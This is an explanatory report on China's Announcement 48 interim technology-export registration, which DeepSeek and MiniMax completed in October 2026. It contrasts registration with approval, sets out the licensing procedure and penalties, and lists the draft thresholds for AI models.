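# The Chinese approval for DeepSeek and MiniMax to deploy AI models overseas (October 2026)

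## What happened in October 2026, and who was involved?

On 22 October 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV), reported that two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed a government registration for publishing their models openly and licensing them abroad. China's commerce and science ministries had introduced the registration requirement on 16 October, in the same notice that proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some English-language outlets called the registration an approval, as in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), but the Chinese reports use *dengji*, which means registration and is legally different from approval.

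The main dates:

- 16 October: the two ministries published Announcement 48. According to 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, it opened a public consultation on additions to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. It also required companies, from that day, to register any export of the listed technologies before making it.
- 22 October: Yuyuan Tantian published its article late in the evening. The business news service Yicai had a summary out at 23:57, 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).
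- 23 October: in a second post, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open models to follow. That night Yicai also reported a notice from MiniMax to the Hong Kong stock exchange, in 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). In it the company confirmed its own registration.
- 15 November: the consultation closed. The duty to register did not lapse with it; it runs until a revised catalogue takes effect.

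### Weights, open release and APIs

A large language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. The finished values are the model's weights. In practice, people say "parameters" when counting the numbers and "weights" when referring to the file that holds them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, alter it or build a product on it without further help from the company that trained it.

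The largest models have more than a trillion parameters. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, calls the count a primary measure of an AI's capabilities. It is a crude one, since a smaller model trained on more or better data can outdo a larger one. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, measures the effort that went in. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would then need

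6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Many recent models, including DeepSeek's, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only that fraction counts in the compute calculation. A model can therefore have an enormous number of parameters but use fairly modest compute. This matters because the draft controls set a threshold for each, according to the October 22 post cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

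A developer can offer a model to foreign users through an open release, an API, or a website or phone app. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Chinese sources call this open source, though the training data and training code often stay private. The developer cannot take the weights back afterwards, and it earns nothing directly from people who run the model on their own machines. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the customer typically pays by the token. A website or phone app works in much the same way, except that a person types the text.

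Two other arrangements lie between these. Overseas licensing gives a party outside China the right to use a model or its technology, usually for a fee and on agreed terms. Local deployment abroad means running the model on servers outside China, whether the developer's own or a customer's. A bank in Singapore that wanted to use a Chinese model without sending its data out of the country would ask for local deployment. To the bank's staff, the model would look just like one reached through an API, but a copy of the weights would be in Singapore.

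### Technology exports and the catalogue

Controls on technology exports apply to know-how, which can leave a country in a contract or a file transfer. Announcement 48 requires companies to register three kinds of export: transferring ownership of a technology to a party abroad, licensing a technology held in China for use abroad, and changing the owner or actual controller of a Chinese technology to a foreign entity. The commerce ministry can add others by notice.

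The ministry's spokesperson gave a shorter test in a question-and-answer statement, which the financial site Jinrongjie (金融界) printed in full as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Deploying a restricted model locally abroad meets the test because the weights have to leave China, but answering a foreign customer's API request does not. The controls apply to the listed technology itself, so they don't cover products made with it.

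The catalogue lists the technologies these rules cover. Its legal basis is Article 20 of China's Foreign Trade Law, and the two ministries have revised it several times since 2001, both adding and removing technologies. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need a licence to export those listed as restricted. This particular control does not apply to unlisted technologies, and the ministry expects the great majority of AI technologies to remain unlisted.

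The October proposal covers 40 technologies, of which 23 are in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. Across the three fields combined, 14 technologies would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The ministry's example of a prohibited AI technology is using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Its example of a restricted one is AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, the search for security flaws in software, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

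The ministry plans an automatic licence for some exports of restricted technology, including the open release of AI technology. In most cases, this simplified procedure would let the export go ahead as soon as the company reports it. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers.

None of these classes applied to the 23 AI technologies in October, because the additions were still a draft. The interim registration was already in force, and exporters had to work out for themselves whether it covered a technology. It also applied to exports they had begun before 16 October and not yet finished.

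### DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, develops large language models and releases their weights openly. It became widely known outside China in January 2025 with R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and that anyone could download. Its leading model line in 2026 was V4, launched in late April, which Chang describes as its first with more than a trillion parameters. People abroad can use DeepSeek's models through its website and app, and businesses can pay for its API. Low prices are a large part of the appeal, and Yicai reported in September that the company was cutting them by as much as 60 percent. On 20 October, two days before the Yuyuan Tantian article, Yicai reported that DeepSeek had also openly released DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to run its models. The release came with accounts that put revenue at $38 an hour for each processor card.

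Until 2026, DeepSeek's funding came from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It then raised outside capital twice within months. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, a news item from the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), puts the first round, in June, at about 51 billion yuan. The second round began in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion. This seems to be the reported $15 billion investment that Stan mentions, by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in the week of the registrations.

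The company registry recorded the second round on 17 November. The 31 investors put their money into a partnership that holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent contributed the most and has 9.57 percent of the partnership, which gives it an indirect stake of roughly 1.7 percent in DeepSeek.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes models that generate text, video and speech. It is best known abroad for its consumer products, chiefly Hailuo, a video generator, and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. It earns money from subscriptions and other in-app spending, and from selling developers API access to its models. When it went public, most of its revenue came from outside mainland China, so an export rule on AI affects its main business.

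On 3 August 2026, MiniMax announced the open release of H3, a multimodal model (one that handles several kinds of media). 钛媒体's *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek* presents it as a bid to become the DeepSeek of multimodal AI. MiniMax also has a line of language models, the M series. The company's shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 under the code 00100 and the name MINIMAX-W; the W means that some shares carry more votes than others. The shares rose more than 10 percent on the day of the H3 announcement, to HK$249.40.

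A company document exists for MiniMax's registration but not for DeepSeek's because MiniMax is publicly listed and posts notices to shareholders through its exchange. DeepSeek is privately held and has no comparable duty to disclose.

Both companies had foreign users long before October. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's models were already available outside China before the registration. The same was true of MiniMax, whose notice to the exchange covers models it had recently released as well as models it expected to release. October's change was a new step that a company had to complete before its next export of a listed technology. Foreign users of either company's app or API could continue as before.

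### Yuyuan Tantian

Yuyuan Tantian, the account that broke the news, belongs to the state media system. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, describes it as a new-media outlet under CCTV. Chinascope's *CCTV*, an English digest of one of the account's articles from April 2025, treats CCTV itself as the publisher and says it uses the Yuyuan Tantian name on several platforms. The account is on the microblogging site Weibo and the messaging app WeChat, where the October 22 post appeared.

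Foreign reporters and traders follow the account mostly because of its record on trade. The article in Chinascope's digest listed calls between China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, and his counterparts in Europe, Asia and Africa about American tariffs. Later that month the account reported that Washington had approached Beijing for tariff talks. investingLive's *US recently reached out to China for tariff talks* (2025), a note for traders written within moments of the news, called this a possible sign of real de-escalation and predicted that it would lift riskier assets. Its reason was that the account "generally reflects state-sanctioned views".

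Because of Yuyuan Tantian's reputation, its post about the two companies' registrations became international news within hours. The account is a media outlet with no legal authority. The registrations are filings in an online system that the Ministry of Commerce runs.

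## What did the state media account report, and what has been confirmed?

Yuyuan Tantian reported both registrations in one sentence near the top of a long article about the draft export controls. MiniMax confirmed its own registration the next evening. Chinese and foreign news outlets relied on Yuyuan Tantian for DeepSeek's registration.

玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026; roughly, "What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") opens with the question of whether China was about to block exports of AI technology, which investors and foreign policy researchers had been discussing. The account said no and cited the two registrations as its first piece of evidence.

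### The key sentence

In a literal translation, "Tanzhu" (the account's name for itself) has learned that, since the publication of the policy, the two leading companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have smoothly gone through registration formalities and completed open release and overseas licensed use. The parts that matter are these:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 谭主了解到 | Tanzhu has learned | The account names no source |
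| 政策公布以来 | since the publication of the policy | Between 16 and 22 October |
| 已顺利履行登记手续 | have smoothly carried out registration formalities | The companies act; no ministry appears |
| 并完成开源和海外授权使用 | and completed open release and overseas licensed use | Goes further than registration |

The copy on the financial site Wallstreetcn, 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, has the same wording, with this sentence in bold.

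The Chinese text uses the verb *lüxing*, the usual one for performing a contract or carrying out a duty, and does not describe anyone granting anything. The last phrase is ambiguous because *shouquan* (授权) can mean that a company licenses something or that an authority authorises it. Licensing is the natural reading because the companies are the subject, and it also fits Announcement 48, which treats licensing a technology for use abroad as a kind of export.

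Taken literally, the sentence means that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed their releases, licences and paperwork since 16 October. That day was a Friday, so they had four full working days before the post. DeepSeek openly released its DeepInfer software in that time, on 20 October, but the account did not connect the release with the registration.

Chinese outlets soon shortened the sentence. Yicai (第一财经) left registration out of its headline and wrote only that the companies had completed open release and overseas licensed use. In the text, it changed "Tanzhu has learned" to "reportedly" (据悉). The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) used almost the same headline, *AI丨DeepSeek及MiniMax完成開源和海外授權使用*, but kept the attribution to what Yuyuan Tantian understood. The technology site IT Home (2026) wrote that the account had "revealed" (透露) the news, which sounds more certain than "has learned".

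### What the English versions added

According to the Reuters text that AsiaOne carried, the companies "have won state approval for global use of their AI models". This version replaces registration with a decision by the state. "Global use" is also too broad, because it would include the apps and APIs that people abroad were already using. The Chinese sentence covers only open release and overseas licensing.

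*China clears DeepSeek and MiniMax for global AI deployment* (2026), from Pakistan's The News International, mentions the registration but adds an approval, implying that the government approved the companies' plans after they registered. The Chinese text does not mention a later approval.

In the translation that Stan quotes, the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This reverses the direction of the licence, because DeepSeek and MiniMax developed the models and license them to others. "Smoothly" also becomes "successfully", a small change that suggests an application that could have failed.

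*China won’t stop its AI from going global* gives the closest English version, saying that the companies "completed the registration process" for releasing models openly and licensing them for overseas use. Even that article calls the step an approval a few lines later. The ambiguity of *shouquan* probably explains some of this, since a translator who takes it to mean authorisation is likely to assume the state gave it.

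### The other claims in the two posts

According to the October 22 post, officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading AI companies to assess it. Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, took part in those discussions. They told the account that the criteria for some AI entries had kept changing since the first version, several months earlier, to keep up with the industry. They thought the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns and that the companies now mostly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

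Liu Hongmei added that the new rules would not disrupt companies' existing plans abroad. She and Liu Jing are the article's only named sources, and it cites them on the drafting and the rules but not on the registrations.

Much of the rest summarizes the draft, including its numerical thresholds for large models. The ministries published the draft for consultation, so readers can check the summary against it.

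The second post, on 23 October, added one factual claim, that overseas users had appealed for other Chinese models to follow. Neither the Reuters text in AsiaOne nor the STAR Market Daily's account, which Cailian Press (财联社) distributed, names or quotes any of these users or gives their number. It is also unclear what they wanted other developers to do, since many Chinese models could already be downloaded and users abroad have no particular reason to care about a filing in Beijing.

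### Why some outlets give the date as 23 October

Yuyuan Tantian published its first post at around 23:00 on 22 October. The Chongqing outlet Shangyou News had a copy up at 23:13:59 under the same title, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (上游新闻, 2026). Wallstreetcn's copy is timestamped 00:11, and Jiemian (2026) ran its version at 00:22, so both carry the next day's date. IT Home's report from the morning of the 23rd correctly dates the post to the previous night.

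The STAR Market Daily dated the news of the registrations to 23 October. It seems to have merged the two posts, because it attributes the registrations and the appeals from overseas users to the same report. When the first post appeared in China, it was still 22 October in Europe and the Americas, so time zones do not explain the difference.

### MiniMax's confirmation

Reuters asked both companies for comment on 23 October, and neither replied immediately. AsiaOne published the Reuters text at 16:40 that day. About six hours later, MiniMax posted its notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange.

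The notice, as Yicai reported it, is more precise than the post. It identifies the procedure as the commerce ministry's technology export registration, cites Announcement 48 as the reason for it, and limits the scope to "certain" recent and expected models.

MiniMax wrote that it had completed the registration required for open release and overseas licensing. Yuyuan Tantian had written that the companies had completed the release and licensing. MiniMax's wording is more plausible, since a company cannot have finished releasing a model that it only expects to release. Yuyuan Tantian probably shortened "completed the formalities for open release" to "completed open release", and the Chinese headlines then repeated the shorter version.

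A company might register a model that is already out because the interim registration also covers unfinished exports. If it released the model in the summer, it could still be negotiating or carrying out licences for it abroad.

MiniMax made the announcement to its shareholders voluntarily, according to 南财智讯's *MINIMAX-W：完成若干模型开源及海外授权使用所需的技术出口登记手续* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news service. Hong Kong's listing rules require even voluntary announcements to be accurate and not misleading, so the notice is better evidence than a social media post with no named source.

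The Securities Times (2026) reported that MiniMax's shares closed more than 16 percent higher on 23 October. The company did not publish its notice until that evening, so anyone who bought the shares that day because of the registration was relying on Yuyuan Tantian's post or on reports of it.

The next day the STAR Market Daily reported that MiniMax's registration covered "some" recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and overseas licensing, citing what its reporters had learned. The wording is very close to the previous night's notice, so the report adds little independent confirmation.

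On 25 October, nearly two days after MiniMax's notice became public, Stan still reported in The Next Web that neither company had immediately replied and that the outlet had not independently verified the post.

### How well supported each claim is

The commerce ministry answered reporters' questions on 16 October, and the STAR Market Daily published the answers the same day. The answers support much of what Yuyuan Tantian wrote about the draft, but they cannot confirm the registrations, which came later.

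| Claim | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The draft would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue | Commerce ministry | Official |
| Most AI technologies would remain free to export | Commerce ministry | Official |
| Open releases would qualify for an automatic licence | Commerce ministry | Official |
| Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get extra help with exports for joint work | Commerce ministry | Official |
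| MiniMax has registered | MiniMax's notice | Confirmed by the company |
| MiniMax's registration covers some recent and some future models | MiniMax's notice; Cailian Press | Confirmed by the company; also in the press without a named source |
| DeepSeek has registered | October 22 post | State-affiliated media only |
| Both companies have completed their open releases and overseas licensing | October 22 post | State-affiliated media only |
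| Officials consulted leading AI companies on the draft | October 22 post | State-affiliated media, partly from two named lawyers |
| Overseas users want other Chinese models to follow | 23 October post | State-affiliated media only |

DeepSeek is more likely to have registered than the claim's grade might suggest. The post mentions both companies in the same sentence, and MiniMax confirmed the central fact about itself within a day. An account this close to the state would also gain little by inventing a filing that the commerce ministry could check in its own system. But MiniMax's notice is not evidence of what, or how much, DeepSeek registered.

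### What is not public

The post and the reported text of MiniMax's notice leave out most of what a foreign customer would want to know:

- Which models the companies registered. The post names none, and MiniMax refers only to "certain" models. H3, which it announced in August, would fit the description of a recent release, but so might others.
- Who will receive the technology. An open release has no particular recipient, but a licence needs a licensee, and neither company's licensees appear in the post or the notice.
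- When each company filed and when it finished. The post gives only the period since 16 October, so it is impossible to tell whether the process took an afternoon or most of a week.
- Whether the ministry attached any conditions or asked for changes. "Smoothly" suggests that nothing went badly wrong, and no more than that.
- What DeepSeek's registration covers. MiniMax's extends to models it has not yet released. If DeepSeek's applies only to existing models, the company may have to register again before it publishes the weights of its next one.

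## Was this an approval or a registration?

It was a registration. The published procedure has no step at which the Ministry of Commerce grants or refuses permission to export. The ministry has other powers to stop an export that it learns about through registration, so a completed registration is weak evidence that officials had no serious objection.

### The draft and the interim registration

Announcement 48 combines two measures with different legal force. One is a draft list of additions to the export catalogue. The ministries invited comments on its scope, technical thresholds, controls and simplified procedures. Until a final version takes effect, companies don't need a licence for a technology that appears only on the draft list, and the ministry cannot issue one.

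The other measure, interim registration, took effect on the day of publication and covers every technology on the draft list. The ministries did not ask for comments on it.

The ministry's question-and-answer statement of the same day cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, whose revised version took effect on 1 March 2026, as the legal basis. Article 18 lets the state ban or restrict exports for reasons such as national security, or take "other necessary measures". Article 20 covers the catalogue and also lets the commerce ministry temporarily ban or restrict technologies outside it if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The ministry did not say which clause it was using. Registration fits best as a "necessary measure", since it neither bans an export nor attaches conditions to one.

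The usual Chinese word for approval, *pizhun* (批准), appears once in the main text of the announcement. It refers to the approval the ministries themselves obtained before publishing the announcement.

Readers who relied on the state news agency could easily have missed how registration works. Xinhua's report on the ministry's statement mentions the requirement in its first paragraph but omits the answer that explains it.

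### How a company registers

1. The company judges for itself whether its technology is on the draft list. If it runs into problems, it can consult the two ministries.
2. It checks whether the transaction is one of the four kinds that need registration: a transfer of ownership, a licence for use abroad, a change of owner or controller to a foreign party, or anything else that the commerce ministry specifies by notice.
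3. Before exporting, it fills in a form on the ministry's online platform for technology trade. The form asks for basic information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export.
4. It can put several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time. Otherwise it should normally file separately.

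Under the last rule, either company's "registration" may have been several filings. A developer that licensed one model to a bank in Singapore and another to a film studio in Japan would normally file twice.

The rule on unfinished exports would cover, for example, a licence signed in September that still requires the developer to hand over the weights in November. The main text does not define when an export is finished, and this is less clear for an open release. The draft excludes technology already public through open release, so a model whose weights anyone could download before 16 October probably needed no registration for the release itself.

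MiniMax's notice nevertheless covers models that it had recently released. Unfinished licences could be the reason, or a foreign partner may have been due to receive technology that MiniMax had not published, such as its training methods.

The announcement's main text gives no deadline for the ministry to respond and no grounds for rejecting a filing. It also does not specify whether a company may export as soon as it submits the form or has to wait for the platform to confirm it.

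### How the ordinary licence works

A technology already listed as restricted needs a licence. The Regulations on Technology Import and Export, in their 2020 version, and the 2009 measures that the two ministries issued to implement the licence system set out the procedure:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province or province-level city. For DeepSeek that would be Zhejiang's, and for MiniMax Shanghai's. A technology classified as a state secret has to pass a secrecy review first.
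2. The commerce department reviews the trade side, including whether the export fits China's trade policy and international commitments. It passes the file to the science department within 5 working days. The science department then has 15 working days to have experts assess the technology, including whether exporting it would endanger national security.
3. The commerce department decides within 30 working days of receiving the application. If it agrees, the exporter gets a letter of intent, valid for three years. Without this letter, nobody may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party or make a binding commitment to it.
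4. The exporter signs a contract and submits a copy, together with the letter, a list of the technical documents it will export and proof of both parties' legal status.
5. The department checks that the contract is genuine and decides within 15 working days whether to issue the licence. The contract takes effect on the day of issue.

The two decisions can take up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus however long the parties need to negotiate. The October 22 post came less than a week after the announcement. A department could work faster than the official limits require, but this procedure would be hard to complete in that time.

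Chinese law also had an older form of registration, for technologies that are not on the catalogue. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, which translates a ministry statement on an earlier revision, describes these as "freely exportable" but subject to contract registration. The exporter submits its contract, and the ministry has three working days to register it and issue a certificate. The contract is valid even without registration.

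| | Contract registration | Interim registration | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Not on the catalogue | On the draft list | Restricted under the catalogue in force |
| What the exporter files | Application and signed contract | Form with recipient, destination, use and value | Application, then signed contract |
| When | No deadline before export in the Regulations | Before export | Before negotiating, and again after signing |
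| Official time limit | 3 working days | None in the main text | 30 working days, then 15 |
| Can officials refuse on policy grounds? | No such step | No such step in the main text | Yes |

Interim registration is closer to contract registration than to a licence. It differs from contract registration mainly in that the company must file before it exports and must state what the technology is for. It can also cover open releases, for which contract registration was poorly suited because a developer that publishes weights for anyone to download has no signed contract to submit.

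### Does registration amount to approval in practice?

There is a reasonable argument that registration involves more than record-keeping. The ministry gave three purposes for it: to learn about demand for exporting these technologies, to improve its management, and to guard against potential export risks. A record of exports would be enough for the first two, but to guard against risks, officials have to be able to act on what they read.

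The Foreign Trade Law gives them several ways to do so. Companies must provide documents about their foreign trade when the authorities lawfully require them. The ministry can investigate trade matters that affect national security. The ministry could also ask the State Council to approve a temporary ban if an export looked dangerous enough.

Interim registration also covers the technologies that the draft would prohibit, including the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. Read literally, the announcement lets a company register an export of that technology and then go ahead, since the prohibition is not yet in force. But the ministry seems very unlikely to allow this. Officials would probably call the company, delay the form or seek a temporary ban.

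Chinese regulators have used a filing as an approval before. Under rules from 2023, many generative AI services must make a filing (*bei'an*) with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they open to the public in China. In practice, regulators review the model's safety and can delay its launch.

DeepSeek and MiniMax also have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on the text of the rules. If the draft becomes final, they may need licences for future models from the commerce ministry, which runs the licensing system. Neither company would gain much by ignoring an informal request to wait.

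This argument is weak because the ministry has these powers whether or not an export is registered, so leaving an export alone doesn't amount to approving it. The ministry could use them against an export that it read about in a newspaper, though registration gives officials earlier and better information. Using the powers also involves formalities: a trade investigation starts with a public announcement, a temporary ban needs the State Council, and a company can seek administrative review of the ministry's decisions or challenge them in court.

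Both registrations went smoothly, which could happen whether the process is an approval or only a registration. There would be much stronger evidence that registration works as an approval if the ministry held a filing for weeks or returned it with a demand to change the model. For October, "registered with the commerce ministry" is accurate, and AsiaOne's word, "approval", goes further than the evidence.

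"Approval" may be a more accurate word once the revised catalogue takes effect. The main text has no provision that turns a registration into a licence, so a company still exporting a restricted technology at that point should expect to need a licence. Even the automatic licence planned for open releases would be a form of permission, however quickly it came. A company could therefore register an export in October and, in principle, fail to get a licence for the next stage of the same deal.

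### Who is the recipient of an open release?

The registration form suits a deal between two parties. A developer licensing a model can enter the customer's name, the country, the use and the price, but almost none of these fields has an obvious answer for an open release.

The developer does not know who will download the weights or where those people are, and it usually charges nothing for them. It can describe the model's intended use, but not how the people who download it will use it. The rule on separate filings adds to the difficulty. Taken literally, it would require one form for each person who downloads the model.

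An open release is not obviously a technology export. The Regulations define an export as moving technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and putting a free file on a website doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The ministry has settled the question in practice by including open release among the exports that would qualify for an automatic licence. Of the four kinds of transaction, open release comes closest to licensing a technology for use abroad, since developers normally publish weights with licence terms that anyone may accept.

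The main text does not explain how to complete the form in this case. A company could plausibly:

- enter the website that hosts the weights as the recipient, and that website's country as the destination;
- enter the general public and all countries;
- enter an overseas subsidiary or partner that handles the release.

The first option gives the ministry a real name and address, but the host only stores the file and has little to do with how people use the model. The second is the most honest option but the least informative. The third would work for a company whose foreign subsidiary publishes the model, though the technology then moves twice, first to the subsidiary and then to everyone else. Neither company has disclosed what it entered.

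With any of these answers, the ministry learns which model a company is about to release, but not who will use it. The ministry could intervene in a licence with a foreign customer halfway through the contract, but it can only influence an open release before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Registration is therefore its only useful chance to act on an open release, which is a point in favour of the reading that registration works as an approval.

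### What are the penalties for not registering?

The main text of Announcement 48 does not specify a penalty. Any penalty would most likely come from Article 73 of the Foreign Trade Law, which punishes anyone who exports a prohibited technology, exports a restricted one without a licence, or fails to carry out the "necessary measures" under Articles 18 and 19. If interim registration is such a measure, skipping it is an offence under Article 73. The ministry has not said so, but it cited Article 18 when it introduced the requirement.

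Where no other law or regulation sets a penalty, Article 73 provides for the following:

- The ministry orders the company to correct the violation and confiscates its illegal gains.
- If the gains are 500,000 yuan or more, it adds a fine of one to five times that amount.
- If the gains are smaller, or there are none, the fine is up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000).
- For three years, the authorities may refuse to accept the company's applications for export licences. Alternatively, they may ban it from the relevant trade for one to three years.
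- If the conduct amounts to a crime, the company also faces prosecution.

Suppose a developer licenses a listed model abroad for 10 million yuan without registering. If the ministry counted the whole fee as illegal gains, it would confiscate the 10 million yuan and add a fine of 10 million to 50 million yuan. An open release brings in no licence fee, so the fine would probably be capped at 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a well-funded developer. A ban would hurt much more, because banks cannot process the related foreign payments while it lasts.

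A defence lawyer could argue for a much lighter penalty under Article 72, which covers companies that fail to register contracts for freely exportable technology. The technologies on the draft list are still not in the catalogue, so they are freely exportable. Under Article 72, a company gets a warning and an order to register, and is fined up to 50,000 yuan only if it refuses. But the ministry cited Article 18 instead of Article 17, which sets the contract registration rule, and this suggests that the heavier penalties apply.

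### Does registering mean that a company thinks its technology is listed?

Strictly, only the technologies on the draft list need interim registration, and the exporter decides whether its own technology is among them. On this reading, DeepSeek and MiniMax both concluded that at least part of what they were exporting was on the list. MiniMax's notice supports this, since it describes the registration as required for its open releases and overseas licensing.

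Even a company that thought its model was probably not listed would have good reason to register as a precaution. If completing the form costs 10,000 yuan in staff time and a missed registration would cost 500,000 yuan, registering is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is above 2 percent (10,000 / 500,000). These figures are illustrative and leave out the risk of a ban, which would lower the threshold further.

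Even before the draft, many smaller developers kept their overseas business conservative because they had to judge the compliance limits themselves, according to the founder of an AI start-up that sells to businesses abroad. The founder was speaking to the STAR Market Daily, in the report that Cailian Press distributed. These developers now have a draft list to check against, but they still have to judge for themselves whether they comply.

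Registering too readily is also risky, because a company that has put a model on the form will find it harder to argue later that the model needs no licence. A developer confident that its technology fell outside the draft might prefer to keep a written legal opinion on file instead of registering. MiniMax and DeepSeek evidently saw less risk in filing. They may have been sure that they were covered or wanted to be on good terms with the ministry, but it is impossible to tell which from the registrations alone.

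### Was the catalogue final by December 2026?

The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the consultation closed on 15 November. If there was no final version, interim registration remained in force and the AI additions did not yet carry a licensing requirement.

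A gap of a few weeks would be normal. For the revision that added battery cathode technology, the ministries opened a consultation in January 2025 and published the final catalogue that July, a little over six months later. At the same pace, the AI additions would become final in late April 2027. The ministries could move faster this time, but they have less need to, because interim registration already gives them notice of the exports they care about.

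## Which AI technologies does the draft cover, and do the two companies' models fall under it?

The draft covers the largest and highest-ranked AI models, models trained on data that Chinese law treats as sensitive, advanced agents, AI chip design, the technology behind very large computing clusters, and a few tools for cybersecurity and voice recognition. Based on published figures, DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below the parameter threshold and almost certainly below the compute threshold, so it could qualify as a large model only through its ranking. There are too few published figures to tell whether MiniMax's newest models qualify. Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, is well over the parameter threshold.

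### The 23 entries

Announcement 48 sorts the 23 AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and puts the details in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an English-language explainer, gives the annex's main thresholds and their codes. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), describes the conditions at greater length.

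Each code in the catalogue has two digits for the year, two for the industry and two for a sequence number, followed by J for prohibited (*jinzhi*) or X for restricted (*xianzhi*), according to the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The largest models have the code 266504X, so they are a restricted item announced in 2026. Each entry then gives the name of the technology and its "control points", the conditions that decide what the entry covers.

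Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds a few entries on chips and information processing. Together with the ministry's own examples, these accounts give the following picture:

| Group | Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service (266501J) | Prohibited |
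| Large models | Models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Restricted |
| Large models | Core technology of models that meet a test of compute, size or ranking (266504X) | Restricted |
| Agents | High-performance agents used specifically or mainly in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Agents | Planning, coordination and tool use above set performance levels (266505X) | Restricted |
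| Computing clusters | Design of AI processors, flash memory and memory chips (266506X) | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | Links, fault tolerance and scheduling for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators (266507X) | Restricted |
| Information processing | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Information processing | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Restricted |
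| Information processing | Voiceprint recognition and other AI information processing | Restricted |

The table has fewer than 23 rows because some rows combine several technologies. The announcement's main text does not assign individual technologies to the four groups, so the placement of chip design and the two cyber entries is an inference. The October 22 post discusses chip design and cluster links together as the physical base for AI, which supports grouping them.

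Only three of the AI technologies in these accounts are prohibited, and none of the three concerns chips or clusters. The ministry has published the split between prohibited and restricted technologies only for AI, biomedicine and solar power combined.

### The three tests for large models

A developer needs a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions, according to Nanfengchuang:

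- its training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability has reached "a globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平), meaning the top ten.

The October 22 post gives the same figures but uses "more than" for the first two. It also presents all three as examples and doesn't mention that meeting one is enough. Token Runner, which worked from the annex, and Nanfengchuang both give the thresholds as "at least", so a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters would be covered.

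The ranking test is harder to apply. Token Runner reports that a note in the annex defines the top ten by mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, which leaves several questions for a developer trying to work out whether it needs a licence.

Whether a model meets the test depends on which evaluations count. Public leaderboards measure coding, mathematics, general knowledge and human preference, among other things, and a model can easily rank sixth on one and twentieth on another. The test would cover many more models if a single good result were enough than if the ministry took an average.

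It would also need to know what counts as one model. American developers each offer several models, often with several settings that leaderboards list separately. *中国大模型训练如何突破算力瓶颈* (刘, 段 and 杨, 2026), an article in the Economic Observer, cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models about seven months behind on average. A few American companies could fill the top ten if every version counts, but several Chinese developers would probably be in it if each company gets only one place.

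Models that generate video, images and speech have separate leaderboards, so a video model could rank third in the world in its category without appearing in any general ranking. The reported wording does not make clear whether a category ranking would count. The answer could determine whether the draft covers MiniMax's models.

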